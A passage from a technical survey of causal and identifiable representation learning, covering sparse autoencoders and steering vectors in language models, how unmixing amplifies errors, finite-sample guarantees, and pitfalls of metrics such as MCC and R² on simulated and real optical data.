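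Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated. But concepts that often occur together can still have perpendicular directions, because the matrix A does not depend on how often they occur together. The superposition hypothesis even assumes nearly perpendicular directions, which is close to what dictionary learning needs. Whether dictionary learning's guarantees apply to a given model therefore depends on the model's directions, which nobody knows in advance.

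An SAE's encoder can also be a problem. Classical methods search for the best sparse code separately for each input, while an SAE saves time by applying one fixed rule, usually a matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that such a rule cannot always find the best code, even when the correct dictionary is recoverable. Consistent with this, Garg and colleagues showed that adding a constant and a nonlinear function to a linear probe does not greatly increase the number of concepts it can read.

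Some researchers now modify the language model to suit the SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that trains the two together and forces the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular. This makes the sparse code unique, but the code describes the modified model rather than the original. An SSAE does not modify the model and allows nearly parallel directions, but it can recover only concepts that change within its training pairs.

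### Using selected texts or the model's behaviour

Other methods use different information about the texts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) represents a concept as an affine subspace, the set of points where one or more linear functions of the hidden variables have fixed values. The learner receives several datasets, each selected so that a particular concept approximately holds. Because the method recovers only the chosen concepts, n + 2 sufficiently different datasets can be enough for n concepts, even if there are many more hidden variables.

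In their language model experiment, Rajendran and colleagues assume that the model has already undone the nonlinear part of the mixing. They replace the steering vector with a steering matrix, so the change can depend on the current activations. They test the matrices on TruthfulQA, but a better truthfulness score would not show that other concepts stayed the same.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's behaviour. In the main example, a model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-paid occupations, low-paid occupations, men in mid-paid occupations, and women in mid-paid occupations. The goal is to recover the two concepts behind these classes,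 occupation and gender, without labels for either.

The method trains a small network on top of the language model's last layer and combines both steps:

1. The network must predict the class of behaviour through an inner product. If the true concepts determine the class probabilities in the same way, this recovers them up to an affine transformation.
2. For each pair of classes, the network must find examples whose codes differ in only one coordinate. If every concept is the only one that has to change between some pair of classes, this leaves only order and scale unknown.

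The first step also needs enough classes with different weights, as in the earlier theorem on predictors, and its assumption about the class probabilities is hard to verify for a model's behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated behaviour, so they knew the true concepts. The table shows the MCC with and without the requirement in step 2.

| Model | Prediction and reconstruction | With sparse changes |
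|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.81 |

For Llama, Goyal and colleagues also tested published SAEs with about 32,000 features. Together, the features contained almost all the information about the two concepts, but the two features that best predicted the behaviour did not separate the concepts. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept, the highest disentanglement score was 0.76, compared with 0.86 for their method. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the SAEs were not trained to predict this behaviour.

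Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's refusals, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The groups differed along separate coordinates, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. The true concepts are unknown, and the training encourages differences along single coordinates, so this separation is weak evidence for their interpretation.

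### Different vectors with the same effect

A model's behaviour alone may not determine a unique steering vector, even for a single concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider directions in which small changes to the activations do not affect the model's output. If such directions exist, adding one to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, at least while the effect is approximately linear.

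They tested this on the middle layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, with five traits such as formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length one made little difference to the traits of the generated text. For each trait, they also compared a vector from contrasting prompts with one along the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions but had similar effects.

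The most striking case was sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that many different vectors can steer the same trait. But if both vectors affect sentiment, they should push it in opposite directions, since they point in largely opposite directions themselves. The similar results could also mean that neither vector had much effect, so such a test needs to compare both with the unsteered model.

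## How errors in the first step affect the second, and how results are measured

The theorems behind the second step assume infinite data and a representation that satisfies ẑ = Lz exactly. A trained encoder produces ẑ = Lz + e, where e is the part of ẑ that Lz does not explain. Even the correct unmixing matrix L⁻¹ then returns z + L⁻¹e, so the second step can enlarge an error that was small after the first.

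### How unmixing amplifies errors

The largest and smallest singular values of a matrix are the largest and smallest factors by which it can multiply a vector's length. For L in the running example, they are 2.62 and 0.38. The inverse of L has the reciprocals of these as its singular values, so it multiplies the length of e by a factor between 0.38 and 2.62. For example, it turns an error of (0.053, −0.085), which has length 0.1, into (0.138, −0.223), which has length 0.26.

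The amplification is much worse if L is nearly singular. Suppose the first step had produced

ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂
ẑ₂ = z₁ + 1.1z₂.

The two coordinates are now nearly equal, so the learner has to compute ball 2's position as 10(ẑ₂ − ẑ₁), which multiplies any error in the difference by ten. The smallest singular value is about 0.05, so an error of length 0.1 can grow to 2.05, more than the standard deviation of either ball's position.

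The table shows the result when both coordinates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the learner then applies the exact inverse.

| | Running example | Nearly singular L |
|---|---|---|
| R² before unmixing | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| MCC before unmixing | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| MCC after unmixing | 0.99 | 0.63 |

With the nearly singular matrix, the correct second step lowers the MCC from 0.92 to 0.63. R² only weakly indicates this problem, because the regression behind it can use the sum of the positions, which the errors barely affect, and the fact that the balls usually land close together.

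How much errors in the first step affect the second depends on the condition number of L, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. Rescaling the whole representation doesn't change this effect, because it rescales the errors too. The condition number is about 7 in the running example and 42 in the nearly singular one. The theorems for the first step guarantee that L is invertible, but not that its condition number is small.

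In practice, the learner also has to estimate the unmixing matrix. If its estimate is L⁻¹ + Δ, the result is z + L⁻¹e + Δẑ, where L⁻¹e is the error from the first step and Δẑ is the error from the second.

### Errors that more data do not remove

Errors from a finite sample shrink as the sample grows. Independent noise in the representation does not, but some methods can tolerate it. For example, in the dataset where ball 2 stays at position 3, noise with equal variance in every direction leaves no combination of ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ exactly constant. But it adds the same variance to every combination whose weight vector has length one, so the least variable of these is still the correct one, a rescaled ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂.

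A small nonlinear remainder can be more harmful, because its best linear fit changes with the distribution of the variables. Suppose ẑ₁ contains an extra 0.05z₁³. For a Gaussian variable with variance σ², the best straight-line fit to z₁³ has slope 3σ². In the ordinary data, where z₁ has variance 1, the remainder adds 0.15 to the weight of z₁. If an experimenter scatters ball 1 more widely, so that its variance is 4, the remainder adds 0.6. The best linear approximation to the encoder therefore differs between the two datasets, even though the encoder is the same. Methods that compare environments rely on a single L, so they would treat this difference as an effect of the intervention.

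Tests for exact rank then fail however much data the learner has, because an intervention that should change the inverse covariance matrix by a rank-one matrix will usually change it by a full-rank one. Counting zeros also fails, because in a picture that shows only ball 1, the unmixed coordinate for ball 2 is a small function of z₁ instead of zero. The learner has to choose a threshold below which a number counts as zero, and a large condition number makes a workable threshold harder to find.

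### Guarantees for nearly correct models

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, ask which identifiability results still hold when their assumptions are slightly violated. They argue that the results for piecewise linear and polynomial mixing may not hold in that case.

Their example has two independent standard Gaussian variables. Rotating each point about the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, leaves the distribution unchanged but bends the axes into spirals. This map is not piecewise linear, so the theorem of Kivva and colleagues excludes it, but a piecewise linear function with enough pieces can approximate it as closely as one likes. The data then look almost exactly like data with no mixing, and no realistic sample would reveal the difference. Polynomials of high enough degree cause the same problem.

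Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with such a function and trained a variational autoencoder on the data, starting from the correct encoder and decoder. Training moved away from the correct solution and converged to a rotation or reflection of the data.

They obtain a more robust guarantee for mixing functions that are close to local isometries. A local isometry preserves small distances and angles, as when someone bends a sheet of paper without stretching it. Two exact local isometries that produce the same observations can differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift. For approximate ones, the proof borrows a theorem from the study of elastic materials: if a map looks almost like a rotation near every point, even a different rotation at each point, then the whole map is close to a single rotation plus a shift. Among all the representations that fit the data, the learner must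 choose the one closest to a local isometry. The result is

ẑ = Az + b + h(z),

where A is a rotation and the average size of h is at most a constant times the mixing function's departure from isometry. A rotation has condition number 1, so undoing it does not amplify h.

For the second step, Buchholz and Schölkopf study ICA on a mixture with a nonlinear part of size η. If the variables are independent and suitably non-Gaussian, the error in the unmixing matrix is proportional to η, and the MCC is at least 1 − Cη² for some constant C.

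This bound looks better than it is because the error in it is squared. If a learned coordinate equals the true variable plus an uncorrelated error η times as large, its correlation with that variable is 1/√(1 + η²). An error of 10 per cent gives a correlation of 0.995, and an MCC of 0.95 allows an error about a third as large as the variable.

The guarantee for the first step does not require independent variables, so one could in principle combine it with a second step designed for causal variables. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the representation closest to a local isometry, and the constants in the bounds depend on unknown properties of the data.

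Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, consider noise that depends on the hidden variables. In their example, the hidden variable is a patient's lung cancer, which affects how deeply the patient breathes in for a chest X-ray. Breathing changes several regions of the image at once, so those regions remain dependent even given the state of the disease, which violates an assumption of earlier theorems. Their bound on the error is again the size of the violation multiplied by a condition number. It limits the distance between the recovered variables and some invertible, possibly nonlinear function of the true ones. They leave approximate recovery of single variables to future work.

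### How many samples the second step needs

Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, derived finite-sample guarantees for the score-based method, which compares gradients of log densities between environments. They assume exact linear mixing and one soft intervention per variable. Soft interventions leave each recovered variable mixed with its direct causes, and the guarantee concerns any error beyond that. With a particular estimator of the scores, the number of samples sufficient to keep this error below ε grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

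The method finds the causal order from the ranks of certain matrices. Matrices estimated from finite data normally have full rank, so the method estimates the true rank by counting only the eigenvalues above a threshold. This threshold must be below the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of any of the true matrices. In simulations with 3, 5 and 10 variables, that eigenvalue shrank exponentially as the number of variables grew. The required sample size can therefore grow much faster with the number of variables than it appears to from the formula.

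Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, obtain a faster rate for linear causal models and interventions that hold several variables constant at once. The targets can be unknown, but they must satisfy the active-set condition. In each environment, the data fill a flat subspace spanned by the columns of the mixing matrix that belong to the varying variables. The learner finds a variable's column as the one direction common to all the environments in which that variable varies. For n samples of p observed numbers, with at most r variables varying in any environment, the average error per column is of order

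√(r log(pn)/n),

so halving it takes about four times as much data.

This rate treats the condition number as fixed. The full bound contains its square, which is about 47 for the matrix L of the running example and 1,770 for the nearly singular one. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may grow more slowly. The method also recovers the causal graph if no causal influence is too weak and the learner has ordinary data under two different sets of noise variances.

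Both papers assume that the observations are an exact linear mixture. In the two-step strategy, this means e = 0, so the bounds cover sampling error in the second step but not error carried over from the first.

### Estimating the variables from a noisy mixture

A learner who knew how the positions were distributed, including how closely ball 2 follows ball 1, could estimate z from a noisy mixture more accurately than the exact inverse does. In the nearly singular example, the exact inverse gives errors with a variance of 2.2 for ball 1 and 2.0 for ball 2. The learner could reduce these variances to about 0.19 and 0.17.

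Empirical Bayes methods learn the necessary facts about this distribution from the noisy data themselves. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, apply the idea to observations x = Az + noise from several environments. They rely on Tweedie's formula. If y is a true value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the best estimate of the true value is

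y + σ² s(y),

where s is the score of the noisy measurements. For example, if the true value is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and the noise also has variance one, then s(y) = −y/2 and the best estimate is y/2. The learner never needs the distribution of the true values, only that of the measurements.

The algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Use the current estimate of A to turn each observation into one noisy measurement per hidden variable.
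2. Estimate the scores and apply Tweedie's formula. The score for each variable depends only on that variable, its direct causes, and whether the environment intervened on it.
3. Update A and the noise variance to fit the improved estimates.

Wu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the causal graph and the targets of every intervention. They also assume that the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions and that the columns of A are perpendicular. They show how to drop the last assumption, but their main simulations used perpendicular columns of equal length. Such a matrix has condition number 1, so these simulations did not include the kind of amplification seen in the nearly singular example.

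In one test, the hidden variables were real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine conditions, and only the mixing and the noise were simulated. The method roughly halved the squared error in the hidden variables compared with versions that did not use Tweedie's formula. However, the simpler versions and one that ignored the intervention labels estimated A most accurately. Wu and colleagues suggest that the labels may have been less useful with this data, since the conditions targeted only six of the proteins.

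A more accurate estimate does not always separate the variables better. In the nearly singular example, the best estimate of ball 1's position is about 0.44z₁ + 0.37z₂ plus noise. It is accurate because the balls usually land close together, but it would be misleading if someone moved ball 2 alone. This is a good reason to use the intervention labels, as Wu and colleagues do.

### Training the steps separately or together

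If the steps run in sequence, the second cannot recover information the encoder has lost or undo its nonlinear distortions, and applying L⁻¹ may amplify these errors. However, each step is simpler, and in tests where the true variables are known, measuring R² after the first step and before the second shows which one failed.

Joint training can help correct the encoder's errors. The two-level optimisation of Lachapelle and colleagues scores the encoder by how well sparse predictors perform on its output. Without a sparsity limit, an encoder that is exactly linear in the true variables may fit only marginally better than one that is slightly nonlinear, or no better at all. The limit would favour the linear encoder, because sparse predictors fit better on its output.

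Joint training is harder to optimise and diagnose than sequential training. For example, the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues failed on some linear mixtures that a specialised algorithm could undo. A sequential method can use such an algorithm for its second step. With perfect optimisation and unlimited data, both approaches would reach the same solution, so the choice between them depends on practical considerations.

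### Choosing settings without the true variables

Most theorems assume that the representation ẑ has one coordinate per hidden variable, but the number of hidden variables, d, is rarely known. If ẑ were an exact linear mixture with spare coordinates, its covariance matrix would have rank d, so counting the nonzero eigenvalues would give d. A nonlinear remainder can raise the rank above d. For example, the representation (z₁, z₂, 0.3z₁²) comes from two variables but has a covariance matrix of rank three. Discarding directions with little variance would help here, but it could also remove a real variable that varies only slightly.

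Sometimes there is no single right number of variables. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage equals current times resistance, so these four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A representation of temperature and current would lose no information, though someone expecting four variables might judge it incomplete.

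The learner must also choose penalties, thresholds and network sizes. Prediction error on held-out data, the usual guide, can't distinguish the separated variables from a linear mixture of them, because unpenalised linear predictors do equally well on both.

Held-out data can help if they test the assumption behind the second step. Suppose a learner has found a coordinate that stays constant while ball 2 is fixed at 3. A new dataset with ball 2 fixed at 5 can test this coordinate, because one that also depends on ball 1 will usually vary in it. Models that include a causal graph also predict how the distribution changes between environments. Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare such models by their likelihood on held-out data, which can reveal a wrong graph or wrong intervention targets.

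### What MCC and R² can miss

Even researchers who know the true variables can misjudge a result if they report only one score. The table compares four representations of the two balls. In the last two columns, ball 2 lands ten times closer to ball 1, which raises the correlation between their positions from 0.71 to 0.995.

| Learned coordinates | R² | MCC | R², balls closer | MCC, balls closer |
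|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂ | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.999 |
| z₁ and z₂ − z₁ | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.55 |
| z₁ and another copy of z₁ | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

In the original data, MCC gives the last two representations the same score, although one contains both positions and the other has lost ball 2. R² distinguishes these two but cannot distinguish the first three from one another, so papers should report both scores. But when the balls land closer together, the representation without ball 2 looks nearly perfect on both.

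One remedy is to compute the correlations on test data in which the variables vary independently. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, after matching learned features to concepts on training data. If the two balls were independent with equal variance, the representation with two copies of z₁ would score only 0.5 on both measures. This remedy requires test data in which someone controls the variables.

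Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX, which replaces correlations with tests of conditional independence. For each learned coordinate and each true variable, they test whether the two are related once the other true variables are known. A coordinate equal to z₁ is correlated with z₂, but not once z₁ is known, whereas 2z₁ + z₂ depends on each variable even when the other is known. The score counts the test results that differ from the expected pattern, so zero is best. Even a perfect representation will sometimes score above zero, because each test can be wrong.

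MCC is also unreliable with few samples. Joshi and colleagues computed it for random numbers unrelated to the true variables. With one coordinate per variable and two samples per coordinate, the average MCC was 0.83. R² on held-out data did not have this problem. They advise against relying on MCC with fewer than about ten samples per coordinate. Studies of language models often have fewer, because these models have thousands of coordinates. They also recommend reporting the score of a random representation of the same size for comparison.

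MCC can also be too low. Suppose a representation stores an angle as its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but neither alone is perfectly correlated with it. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, MCC was about 0.85 when two coordinates encoded each variable this way and about 0.65 when ten did, although no information was missing. MCC can be too high when a representation has fewer coordinates than there are variables. A representation that contained just one of the variables received a perfect score under versions of MCC that average only over the matched pairs.

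### A test on a physical system

Most experiments in this field use simulated data. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides more realistic tests, with about 200,000 images and 3 million video frames from 24 simulated scenes, including robots and traffic. A program still generates the images, so they lack the imperfections of a real camera.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real optical experiment. A light source shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The true variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so the researchers know their exact values and can impose any causal relations among them.

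In the images, pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the brightness of the lights, except where the camera is overexposed. The filters dim the image according to the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the image also show each filter's own angle. A network trained with the variables' true values could reliably predict all five from new images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

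The images also contain noise from the flickering lights and the camera, and its strength depends on the filters. To see whether such details mattered, Gamella and colleagues repeated the tests with a simulator that always produced the same image from the same settings.

They tested three methods, chosen partly because working code was available:

| Method | Information it uses | Result on real data | Result on simulated data |
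|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Interventions on one variable at a time | MCC 0.29 | MCC 0.89 |
| Multiview | Several sensors that share some variables | Recovered the colours but not the angles | Similar |
| CITRIS | Time series with known intervention targets | Failed, with an R² of 0.09 | Failed, with an R² of 0.12 |

Of the three methods, only the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues has a theory that follows the two steps. Gamella and colleagues tested it on data from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as its theory requires, with 10,000 images per environment. It worked fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where it produced very different causal graphs in each of five runs. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing, perhaps because noise makes the effects of interventions harder to detect. They scored the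 method by MCC and graph accuracy, which do not show whether the representation was still a linear mixture of the true variables. A linear R² would have helped to show which step failed.

The multiview method recovered the colours from the camera and a group of light sensors, even though those sensors broke one of its assumptions. It failed on the seemingly easier task of recovering a filter's angle from the camera and a sensor that measured the angle almost directly. The part of the network that processed the sensor readings worked, but the part that processed the images did not recover the angle. The R² for CITRIS measures how well each group of learned coordinates predicts its own variable, and should be close to 1. CITRIS trains several interacting modules, so a failure in one could have affected the others.

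These two methods did about as badly on simulated images, so noise alone cannot explain their failures. Gamella and colleagues searched over many settings and checked their code by repeating earlier experiments, but could not tell how much of the failure was due to wrong assumptions and how much to poor optimisation. In early trials, even a detail as small as a nonzero average in the causal model's noise was enough to make the contrastive method fail.

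The experiment tests only the assumptions about how variables produce observations, because the researchers chose the causal relations themselves. A method that fails in such a simple system is likely to fail in more complicated ones, but success would not guarantee that it works elsewhere.
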